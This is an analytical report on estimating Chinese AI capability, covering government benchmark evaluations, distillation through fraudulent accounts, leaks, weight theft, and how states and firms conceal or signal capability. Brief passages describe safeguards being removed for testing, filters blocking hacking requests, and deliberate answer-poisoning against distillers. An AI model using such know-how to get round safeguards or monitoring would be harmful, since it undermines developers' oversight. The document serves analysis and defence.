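CAISI may feel pressure to find a large gap, because its political superiors want American AI to win. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in a CAISI press release that it was clear that "American AI dominates". However, CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and published the score on each one. It also reported results unfavourable to American companies, including that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests. UK AISI's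 similar findings on GLM-5.2 are stronger evidence against bias, although the two institutes work closely together.

Private tests create a different problem, since outsiders can't check whether PortBench is a good test or whether its tasks happen to suit American models. Publishing the questions would ruin them for future use. Artificial Analysis, a private company, gives some independent support because it also found that open models did worse on its own private tests. But its new index also added different kinds of task, so privacy may explain only part of the change. CAISI could answer more of the objection by letting a trusted outside group inspect PortBench.

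Weak elicitation, or failing to get a model's best performance, is probably the most serious objection for warning purposes, because it makes a rival look less capable than it is. UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to optimise them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Settings also affect American models' scores. On the new Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, a difference almost twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro.

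CAISI reduces this risk by using the developer's recommended settings and repeating some of the developer's published tests. For V4 Pro, it reproduced DeepSeek's score on the GPQA science questions, which is good evidence that it was running the model properly. That match is weaker evidence for long software tasks, where the surrounding tools and the computing budget matter more.

The scoring model is also limited because it gives each AI system only one ability. A textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* lists this as a caveat, since a test may measure several abilities at once. Kimi K3 was near the top at designing web pages and far behind at attacking software, so a single score would describe neither well. CAISI calculates the lag in hacking separately, and that figure is more useful to an official worried about hacking.

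### How distillation affects scores

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can raise some scores more than underlying ability. The trained model improves most on the kinds of questions the developer asked the stronger one. If those questions resemble popular benchmarks, its scores on them may rise sharply while its performance on unfamiliar work improves much less.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a reason for K3's uneven results. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from its models would contain plenty of ordinary programming but little about building attacks. A model trained on those answers could then score close to the frontier on general tests but poorly on ExploitBench.

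This is plausible, but it was The Decoder's hypothesis, not a finding by UK AISI or CAISI. It also doesn't hold as a general rule, because GLM-5.2's lag in hacking was shorter than its overall lag. Less capable models may fall behind first on hard tasks, so doing well on older tests and badly on harder ones is not a clear sign of distillation from a rival. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, had almost the same profile as V4 Pro, scoring 73% on SWE-Bench Verified, 41% on PortBench and 32% on the hacking puzzles.

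Testers can protect an estimate from this effect without settling who copied whom. They can add new tasks unlike any in common use and check whether the model does as well on them as its overall score predicts. If it repeatedly falls short, the overall score overstates how well it will handle new problems, and the estimated lag in months is too short.

### Why released models give only a lower bound

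All these results set only a minimum for what China can do, because its best models may be unreleased. A developer can also improve a model soon after it is tested. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good solutions, so tests of K3 in July underestimated what Moonshot could do with the same base model by October. Moonshot also deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to attack software before releasing it, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), so tests of the public version's hacking skills underestimate what Moonshot could build.

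American companies hold models back too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one, and analysts can't tell which from the test scores.

China has the same problem in judging American laboratories, and it is harder in one respect because the best American models are closed and their developers' filters block many requests about hacking or biology. A Chinese tester might mistake those refusals for lack of ability. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that ordinary customers can't get, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. It published the scores, including 57% for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench against 21% for GLM-5.2, so some of China's best evidence about how well American models can hack may come from the US government.

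## Spying, leaks and companies' own records

Testers can't measure a model that its developer has not released. To learn about one, or about plans for the next training run, an agency needs a person inside the company or a way to read its messages. Little is public about how often agencies get either at AI companies. But some inside information has come out in other ways, including an apparent leak from DeepSeek and American companies' records of who used their models.

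### What a secret source could add

In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from general release. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told the USCC, the congressional commission on China, that Beijing would have to steal Mythos to know what it could do. That was a little too strong, because British and American testers published some of its scores. But no published test would show a Chinese agency how Mythos performed against the particular networks the agency cares about.

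A secret source can also give earlier warning. If a company usually takes three months to turn a trained model into a product, an engineer who passes on the first internal test results could give almost three months' extra notice.

Information about intentions is harder to collect. An engineer may know exactly how good a model is but not what the country's leaders want to do with it, while an official who sat in the decisive meeting may not know whether the plan is technically realistic. An agency would therefore want sources of both kinds, and recruiting even one can take years.

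Intercepting messages doesn't require recruiting anyone, but the person reading them may not understand them. Suppose an engineer writes that a run "diverged at nine trillion". A specialist would see that training had become unstable after nine trillion tokens and that the model would probably be late, while a linguist with no AI background might file the message as office chat. Insiders can also be wrong, since they may overrate their own unfinished work, repeat rumours about another team, or pass on something their employer planted.

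### The Liang Wenfeng transcript

In late July 2026, a document spread across the Chinese internet that appeared to record a nearly four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. DeepSeek had recently raised $7 billion in its first outside financing. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, wrote that Bloomberg had not verified the text and that DeepSeek had not immediately responded to questions about it. They also reported that DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. The document therefore seems unlikely to be a complete forgery, though parts of it may be inaccurate.

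Investors asked most often about training models on Chinese chips. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies. He reportedly considered them equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's latest-generation chips. Cunningham (2026) tested that ratio in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* and found that it depends on the type of work. The last column applies Cunningham's ratios to DeepSeek's allocation.

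| Basis of comparison | Huawei chips per Nvidia chip | Nvidia equivalent of 16,000 Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | About 2 | About 8,000 |
| Raw computation, and answering users | 3 to 5 | 3,200 to 5,300 |
| Training a frontier model | 8 to 10 | 1,600 to 2,000 |

Liang's ratio is reasonable for serving customers, but an analyst who added 4,000 Nvidia chips to an estimate of DeepSeek's training capacity would overstate Huawei's contribution by a factor of two or more.

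Cunningham also compared the allocation with DeepSeek's workload. The 16,000 chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day running only DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro model, or 11 to 17 trillion running mostly the smaller V4 Flash. Customers seemed to need 3 to 10 trillion a day. The chips could therefore plausibly serve most customers and do much of the post-training, the later training that refines a model. Cunningham found no proof that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for V4's pre-training, the hardest part to do without Nvidia chips.

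These calculations show that the claim is possible, but they don't confirm that Huawei delivered the chips, because an invented figure of 16,000 would also have been consistent with them.

Liang also reportedly said that competitors needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". That is consistent with a story in The Information, summarised in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Unnamed sources said that smugglers had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in data centres abroad, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*, Nvidia had rejected an earlier allegation that DeepSeek had H100s, saying its own review indicated that DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s.

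A forger could have read those stories too, so a match with public reports is weak evidence that a leak is genuine. The "6x pricing rule" that *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) takes from the recording is weak evidence for the same reason. If the rule means charging six times cost, it fits the 545% profit margin that DeepSeek published in February 2025, which works out at about 6.5 times cost. A detail that no outsider could have known at the time, and that is later confirmed, would be much better evidence.

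It is still unclear how many chips DeepSeek has. Beliūnas wrote that Liang had described a fleet of 20,000 GPUs, less than half of the 50,000 Hopper chips that Patel and colleagues had estimated eighteen months earlier. One figure may be wrong, or Liang may have left out chips that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer or does not want to discuss.

The most useful remarks may have been about data rather than chips. In the translation published as The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang blames the gap with American companies mainly on a shortage of high-quality labelled data, meaning examples that people have written or graded for training. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on this, and Liang expected China to have dealt with it fairly well within a year. Satellite images and customs records would not show this shortage or the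 work to fix it. The forecast may be optimistic, though, because Liang was speaking to his investors.

Liang said that nobody in the world had found a working method for continual learning, which would let a model keep acquiring knowledge after training. A spy inside DeepSeek could therefore have reported only that the company had promising ideas.

The same translation shows how easily a technical remark can get lost. An investor asks about a coding agent reaching the "MILES/office level", and the translators explain "Miles" as DeepSeek's own training software. More likely, somebody misheard "Mythos" and "Opus", the names of two Anthropic models. Liang's answer then makes sense: he was fairly certain of matching Opus, but matching Mythos was only a goal. If this guess is right, the translators misinterpreted one of the transcript's most valuable statements about DeepSeek's plans.

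### American companies' usage records

American developers can learn about some rivals without spying, because those rivals use their products. Every question to a closed model passes through the developer's servers, which record the account and network address it came from. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models.

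| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

Anthropic looked for groups of accounts that behaved alike. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and their request metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers.

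The MiniMax case is the most interesting for warning. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could see which skills MiniMax wanted to improve. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But a company that blocks such accounts can no longer use them to see what the rival is doing. An intelligence agency might prefer to leave them open for longer, even though that would harm the developer.

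Usage records show how many questions a rival asked, but not how much it learned from the answers. DeepSeek's share was less than 1% of the exchanges. If each one yielded 10,000 tokens, the total would be 1.5 billion, or about a ten-thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. Distillation could still have been important, because developers use such answers mostly in later stages of training, where a small, well-chosen set can matter a lot. But the numbers alone can't support Anthropic's broader conclusion that the laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. That conclusion also suited Anthropic, which supports export controls, because the controls would look less effective if Chinese developers had advanced by themselves.

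The US government took up the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios wrote to federal agencies about "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In their advisory of 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had accused. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies alleged Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, which is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them.

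In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee drew on that advisory, classified briefings and conversations with American AI developers for their joint report. An official who reads Anthropic's post, the advisory and the committees' report might count them as three independent confirmations, though much of the evidence may come from the same company logs. Outsiders can't tell how much the agencies found themselves.

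The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. China's foreign ministry called it "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan (2026), *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry said that distillation was a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US punished Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

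The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. But this doesn't answer the charge that Chinese companies used fake accounts. Some evidence also comes from China itself. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and found some that aimed to acquire Western models' reasoning and to hide signs of copying. The papers show that Chinese researchers work on these methods, but not how much any one company copied.

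The agencies also advised American companies to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. If that works, forecasts based on how much Chinese models gained from distillation in the past will be too high. But the tactic may be hard to keep secret. Lohn noted that Anthropic code leaked in the spring included a routine for poisoning models that tried to copy Claude.

### How theft could produce a sudden jump

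Distillation takes a great many questions and leaves records on the victim's servers, while a thief who stole the weights would need only one copy. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, points out that a finished AI model is just a large file. Whoever has the file doesn't need the data, large cluster and experienced staff required to train the model. Running it still takes chips, but a country that already has many could use them without building anything new, so analysts watching chip shipments, construction sites, papers and recruitment might see no change.

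A government that stole a model's weights would probably not publish them. It might use the model for hacking, so the first outward sign could be a series of unusually skilful attacks. It could also question the stolen model on its own machines and train a Chinese model on the answers, and no American company would have a record of the questions. To outsiders, the new model could look like a domestic breakthrough.

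Stolen training methods would be somewhat easier to notice, because the rival would still have to do its own training run. But the same chips would produce a better model, and analysts might mistake the improvement for the rival's own algorithmic progress.

The advantage from stolen weights would fade as the American developer released better models, since the weights don't explain how to build the next one. Lohn compares this with lithography machines, which are hard to build and keep running even with stolen designs, because much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads. But companies are now writing this kind of knowledge down so that AI agents can use it, which also makes it easier to steal.

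The best place to look for evidence of theft is the victim's own network, so an agency that estimates Chinese capability needs to know about break-ins at American laboratories. Lohn suggested that CISA might be able to require AI companies to report them.

### Documented cases and the Gladstone claim

In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure, including the design of its chips, according to Splice Today's *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question*. These documents could help a rival build better computing systems, but they were not model weights.

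In other cases, Chinese hackers have tried to break into American companies and have sometimes succeeded. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) cites two examples. In one, hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees. In the other, hackers obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that gave access to customers' data. Neither case shows that China has copied a frontier model.

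The two brothers who run the consultancy Gladstone AI went much further in their report, writing that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party). They interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including laboratory staff and former intelligence officers. But some of the testimony they quote is weak. One researcher repeated a joke that the company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. A former OpenAI researcher thought that the company's executives knew the party had probably got in, but stressed that this was a guess. Insiders also told the brothers that foreign states regularly stole model weights, though the public version of the report identifies no stolen model.

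The best specific allegation is that intruders stole intellectual property from a top American technology company's AI data centre. Perrigo reports it in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* but doesn't name the company or the thief. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims about its security appeared outdated. Greg Allen of CSIS thought the general danger was real, because criminal gangs had already obtained Nvidia's secrets by hacking and Chinese intelligence is far more capable.

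The credibility of the Gladstone claim depends on what "penetrated" means. China could plausibly have an informant or a compromised computer at every leading laboratory. It is much less likely to be able to copy any model it wants and give it to Chinese developers. If it could, those developers would have little reason to collect answers through thousands of fake accounts, and the best Chinese models would probably not trail by months. But this argument applies only to what companies receive. A spy agency might keep stolen weights to itself to protect its access, in which case tests of released Chinese models would not reveal the theft.

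## How states and companies hide or display what they have

Much of the information outsiders have about a rival's AI is what the rival chose to tell them. Companies announce models and publish scores, and governments decide which achievements to celebrate. Some of this information is false, and some is true but leaves out what is most impressive or embarrassing.

### The choice between concealing and revealing

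The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long studied how states choose whether to keep military capabilities secret or reveal them. Some capabilities, unlike tanks, stop working once the enemy understands them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of American methods for tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The United States kept these methods secret because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover some of its tracking ability.

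A capability that nobody knows about can't deter an enemy or reassure an ally. A government could announce that it can find an enemy's submarines, but the enemy might not believe it without proof, and the proof might show the enemy how to hide them.

*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) found that in a long peacetime competition, states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it, and when the rival may struggle to counter it. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence messages to prove that Moscow was lying. America had other ways to listen, and changing their communications would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

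A software flaw that an AI model has found is like the submarine secret, because a rival that learns of the flaw can fix it. The model's general ability to find flaws is more like the tank, because no country can repair all its software at once. A government with a strong hacking model could therefore demonstrate the model on one flaw and keep the others secret.

AI methods are also unusually easy to copy. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debated the risk that a technology will spread once a state reveals it. This risk is greater for a training method that fits in a few pages of code than for a fleet of submarines. Just knowing that an approach works can help a competitor decide where to direct its computing power. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model, yet DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, perhaps with some help from distillation.

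Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests revealing what a system can do while withholding the technical details. AI developers do this when they publish a model's scores but keep its weights secret. Holmes also points out that a weapon may perform badly if secrecy prevents its users from practising with it. Similarly, a secret model would not have millions of customers finding its faults.

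A state may also reveal part of a capability to make competitors waste money on countermeasures, as Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure*. An AI company could similarly hint at a breakthrough in a method it had already abandoned, and its rivals might spend months trying to reproduce it.

### Costly signals

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender if it backs down or fails to keep its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) repeats the classic example from earlier research, mobilising troops in a crisis. Mobilisation is expensive, so a government that mobilises is probably more willing to fight than one that only issues threats.

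CSET describes four kinds of cost. A government can make a public promise that it would be embarrassed to break, or spend money it can't recover on something like a testing facility. It can also accept continuing costs, such as accounting for the chips in its data centres, or pay up front for something that may repay the cost later, such as models that are easier to understand.

These signals mostly concern intentions, and Patell and Guest explain why such signals may not reassure anyone about very powerful AI. A government might keep its promises while it is weak and break them once AI has made it much stronger. Its leaders could also be replaced or change their minds.

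The credibility of a displayed capability depends on how hard it would be to bluff. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" for how difficult it is to send a signal without doing what it implies. The table ranks displays of an AI model's ability from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Display | How a bluffer could fake it | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Press claim | Write it | Almost everything |
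| Chosen benchmark scores | Train on the questions or leave out bad results | Performance on unfamiliar work |
| Staged demonstration | Rehearse the tasks or have people help out of sight | Reliability on tasks the audience chooses |
| Public online service | Secretly pass questions to somebody else's model | Who built the model |
| Open weights | Very difficult, because testers can run the model themselves | Chips, cost, training data and any better model kept back |

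This ranking applies only to claims about what a model can do. Open weights are excellent evidence of that, but they are hardly better than a press release as evidence of which chips trained the model.

### Huawei's 7-nanometre phone

Asia Times reported that Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone on 29 August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, was visiting China. Raimondo's department enforced the export controls meant to keep China from making advanced chips. Huawei advertised the phone's satellite calls but gave no information about the power of its processor, according to Reuters. Chinese buyers took the phone apart on video and posted tests in which it seemed to download faster than leading 5G phones.

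TechInsights, a Canadian company that dismantles electronics, measured the chip at 107 square millimetres, 2% larger than an earlier Huawei processor that TSMC had made. Features on the silicon suggested that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made this one. Its circuits were finer than those of SMIC's 14-nanometre process but coarser than those of 5-nanometre chips, so the analysts concluded that it was a 7-nanometre chip. (These numbers name generations of chipmaking, and smaller numbers mean more advanced ones.) TechInsights announced the result five days after the launch.

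James points out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that TSMC and Intel had both made 7-nanometre chips with older machines. Many people had assumed that such chips required EUV machines, which China could not buy. The older method, multiple patterning, prints a single layer in several steps, which takes longer and probably ruins more chips. SMIC was also using its second-generation 7-nanometre process, so its achievement was less sudden than it looked.

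The phone was strong evidence that SMIC could make the chip, because anyone could buy one and open it, but it was much weaker evidence of how many chips SMIC could make or at what cost. Raimondo told a U.S. House committee on 19 September that the announcement had been upsetting, but that there was no evidence China could make 7-nanometre chips "at scale". *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone* (Lim, 2023) quotes an analyst who thought Huawei was probably losing money on every chip.

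Phone sales could later give a minimum estimate of processor production, since every phone needs a processor. But they would have been a poor guide to the production of AI chips, which are much larger and have lower yields.

Congressman Darrell Issa told Raimondo that the timing of Huawei's launch during her visit "wasn't an accident". China's foreign ministry said that Huawei had chosen the date itself, according to Verdict, a business news site. If Huawei had been equally likely to launch on any day in August or September, the chance of the launch falling within Raimondo's four-day visit was about 7%, so coincidence is unlikely but quite possible. Either way, the timing is not evidence of what SMIC could make.

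Huawei could not have sold the phone and kept the processor secret for long, so it could choose only when and how to reveal it. The phone was at most one reason Washington tightened its controls that October, since officials already knew the old rules were weak.

### Meituan's 50,000 chips

On 30 June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, announced LongCat-2.0, a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters. According to The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*, Meituan called it the first trillion-parameter model to be both trained and run in everyday use on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips. That would be a significant advance, since DeepSeek had earlier failed to train a model on Huawei's chips.

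*Meituan open-sources LongCat-2.0 as China's domestic AI stack gains momentum* (Li, 2026) reported that LongCat-2.0 had run anonymously as Owl Alpha before it was announced, so users could judge it without knowing who had made it. Meituan published the weights on 6 July, according to *China's Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (China Economic Review, 2026). Outsiders could then test the model's ability directly, but its training history was harder to check.

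Cunningham tested the claim by estimating how much computation the model needed:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. Meituan said it had trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens, which implies about 10²⁵ operations. Training would have taken 33 times as many if every parameter had been active, so the total parameter count makes the training run sound much larger than it was. Holmes describes a similar effect at sea, where Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and antennae on deck, while better American ships kept their missiles inside the hull.

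Meituan did not name the Chinese chip it used to train its LongCat-2.0 model, but said it had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. That rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes. Meituan's announcement also mentions HCCL, Huawei's software for passing data between chips, according to 杨 (2026), *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* ("Meituan releases trillion-parameter model LongCat-2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips").

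Cunningham estimated that 50,000 of the chips would need about 33 days, assuming that they ran at 30% of their peak speed and lost some time to failures. Meituan separately said that its cluster could process more than a trillion tokens a day, which implies less than 35 days for 35 trillion tokens. The two results agree well, but both depend on Meituan's own figures, so they show that its account is consistent but not that it is true.

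Chip supply is a more independent check. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, so Meituan would have needed only about a tenth of that year's shipments.

The claim is probably true, but it covers less than many readers might assume. "Domestic" chips may contain dies that TSMC made in Taiwan. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, says that the "full training run" and deployment used the cluster, but it doesn't mention earlier experiments. Cunningham estimates that a final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model, so the claim could be true even if Meituan did most of its research on Nvidia chips. Meituan also didn't report how long the run took, how efficiently the chips worked or how often they failed.

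Meituan's claims about LongCat's ability were less reliable. The company compared the model with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and reported a score of 59.5 on one software test, ahead of GPT-5.5's 58.6. Outside tests cited by Cunningham put LongCat closer to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper Google model, and well below the leading models.

### Reasons to overstate and understate

Meituan had reason to want attention. It was a late entrant to a crowded and well-funded industry and launched its first model only in late 2025, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Investors can reward even an unconfirmed claim, as they did after the report about Z.ai's data centre.

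Others would also gain from Meituan's claim. Huawei could sell more chips, and both the Chinese government and American companies that want to sell chips to China could argue that American export controls had failed. A government might also exaggerate its AI capabilities to deter an attack, although a rival that believed the exaggeration might speed up its own work.

A company with smuggled chips has the opposite incentive, since an honest count could expose its suppliers and bring sanctions. This may be why Liang Wenfeng reportedly gave DeepSeek's investors a much lower chip count than outsiders had estimated. A leading country may also want to appear less advanced than it is. Patell and Guest warn that rivals might take extreme preventive action if they feared that American AI threatened their survival, and a Chinese lead could cause similar fears in Washington.

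A company can exaggerate and conceal in the same statement. If it falsely says it trained a model on Huawei chips, it overstates what Huawei can do and hides its own Nvidia chips. An analyst who discounts every Chinese claim would underestimate the company's computing power, because it has more than it admits.

Boasts can still be useful as upper limits on what a company can do. Huawei has published an ambitious plan for its future chips, and it has an incentive to make that plan look good. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei meets the plan, its chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Unless Huawei is hiding something better, the gap is probably at least that large.

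### American displays

American officials say that they both hide and display capabilities. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." A Chinese analyst should therefore assume that the Pentagon has not shown all of its best capabilities.

American companies' limited releases deserve the same scrutiny as Meituan's announcement. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, it was also advertising how powerful the model was. Because withholding a product costs sales, the claim is more credible than an ordinary boast. But CSET cautions that companies may see such costs differently from governments. A company that lacked the chips to serve many customers, for instance, would lose few sales by delaying a release.

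British and American government testers' own results supported Anthropic's claim. That should satisfy most Western readers, but an analyst in Beijing might suspect both groups of wanting American AI to look strong. The fixes that software developers publish after a model finds flaws in their code would be better evidence for Beijing, because Chinese engineers could examine those flaws themselves.

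Foreign governments may also see a company's publicity as a message from the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of American state power, although DeepMind is a company based in London. Issa made a similar assumption about Huawei's phone. An American developer trying to impress customers could therefore alarm Beijing without any official intending it.

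### Checking for deception

An analyst should write down exactly what the company claimed, then look for evidence that reached outsiders by a different route. China Economic Review, Li and The Standard all reported Meituan's announcement, but they were repeating one source. Delivery records from Huawei or an account from a former engineer would add much more.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that an analyst initially gives Meituan's claim even odds. A company that had trained on Chinese chips might announce it 90% of the time, while one that had secretly used Nvidia chips might make the same announcement 30% of the time. The announcement is then three times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the claim's probability from 50% to 75%. Separate delivery records that are five times as likely if the claim is true would raise the odds to 15 to 1, a probability of about 94%. But if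 Meituan supplied the records itself, the analyst could not multiply the two ratios, and the probability might stay close to 75%.

Rivals can plant evidence in several places at once. In the 1980s French intelligence obtained documents showing which Western technologies the KGB wanted. Green and Long describe how the United States then allegedly fed the Soviets false details about stealth aircraft, so that they would know the aircraft worked but misunderstand how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Chinese officials can read how Epoch counts cooling fans in satellite images, and could put fans on an empty building. Evidence is more trustworthy if the rival did not know anyone was collecting it.

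The analyst should also consider what a bluff would have required. To fake its 7-nanometre chip, Huawei would have needed a secret supply of foreign processors that looked like SMIC's work under a microscope. Meituan would have needed only consistent numbers and staff who kept quiet, although as a listed company it would have risked trouble with regulators and investors.

Asking who gains from a claim is useful, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. China gained from the news about Huawei's phone, but the chip in the phone was real. Admissions that hurt the speaker usually deserve more trust, though they can also be self-serving. Liang blamed DeepSeek's lag on a shortage of labelled data when he was talking to investors, whose money could help fix the shortage.

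A company's record also helps analysts judge its claims. DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 was accurate for what it covered, so its next technical report deserves more trust than a first report from an unknown company. But a government that wanted to spread one important lie would have reason to choose a company with a good record, so analysts should check any claim that could change policy, whoever makes it.

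## Making a warning list for a secret crash programme

A government that ordered a crash programme to reach AGI could hide the order and tell its scientists to go on publishing, but it would still need chips, electricity and people. During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies could rarely learn what Soviet leaders had decided, so they listed what an army has to do before it attacks and watched for those steps. Analysts can use the same method to look for a secret AI programme.

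### How the method works

Intelligence agencies began compiling warning lists in about 1948. Cynthia Grabo, who specialised in strategic warning from 1949 until 1980, explained the method in a classified textbook. A shorter version was published as *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002).

The analyst starts with a hypothesis that evidence could count against, such as "China's leaders have ordered a state-directed, high-priority effort to reach AGI, and are hiding it." "China is working on AGI" is too vague, because DeepSeek openly says it is pursuing AGI.

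Next, the analyst lists what the rival would have to do, or would probably do, if the hypothesis were true. Cold War analysts drew up these lists from logic, the rival's military doctrine and its behaviour in recent crises. No country is known to have run a crash programme for AGI, so an AI analyst must draw on cases in other fields, such as China's secret lithography laboratory.

The analyst then has to turn each step into something a collector could notice. A list for the Soviet Union might replace "mobilisation" with a dozen specific actions, and a list for an AI programme might replace "pooling chips" with "two cloud companies cancel customers' contracts in the same month". Grabo kept items on the list even when collectors were unlikely to see them, because collectors sometimes get lucky.

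The analyst also needs a baseline of normal activity. Grabo estimated that things are normal about 95% of the time, so an agency that reported "nothing unusual" every day would usually be right even with no information. For Chinese AI, normal activity already includes new data centres, rising chip production and travel restrictions on researchers, so more of the same is weak evidence of a secret crash programme.

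Finally, analysts should agree in advance, and in writing, which findings would make a secret crash programme seem more or less likely. People tend to fit new reports to what they already believe, and a written record makes this harder.

A warning list can't replace the analyst's judgment. Even in a major crisis, a rival takes only a fraction of the listed steps, and collectors see fewer still. Grabo wrote that merely ticking items off has never produced a warning. Analysts also can't use the method to predict a date. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz argues in *Indications and Warning in an Age of Uncertainty* that it shows when a rival's posture has become more dangerous, but that policymakers have come to expect predictions of specific events.

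### A list for an AGI crash programme

The nearest public precedent is CSET's "watchboard", a database for following China's progress towards more general AI. Hannas, Chang and colleagues started it in *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), using their descriptions of work at about 30 Chinese organisations. It tracked open research, so a list for a secret programme needs different items.

The lead times below are rough judgements, counted from the first usable warning to the programme's first finished model.

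| Step | Sign to look for | Visibility | Possible lead time | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership decision | A new body with its own budget and power over AI companies | Low, unless announced | One to three years | Ordinary industrial policy or regulation |
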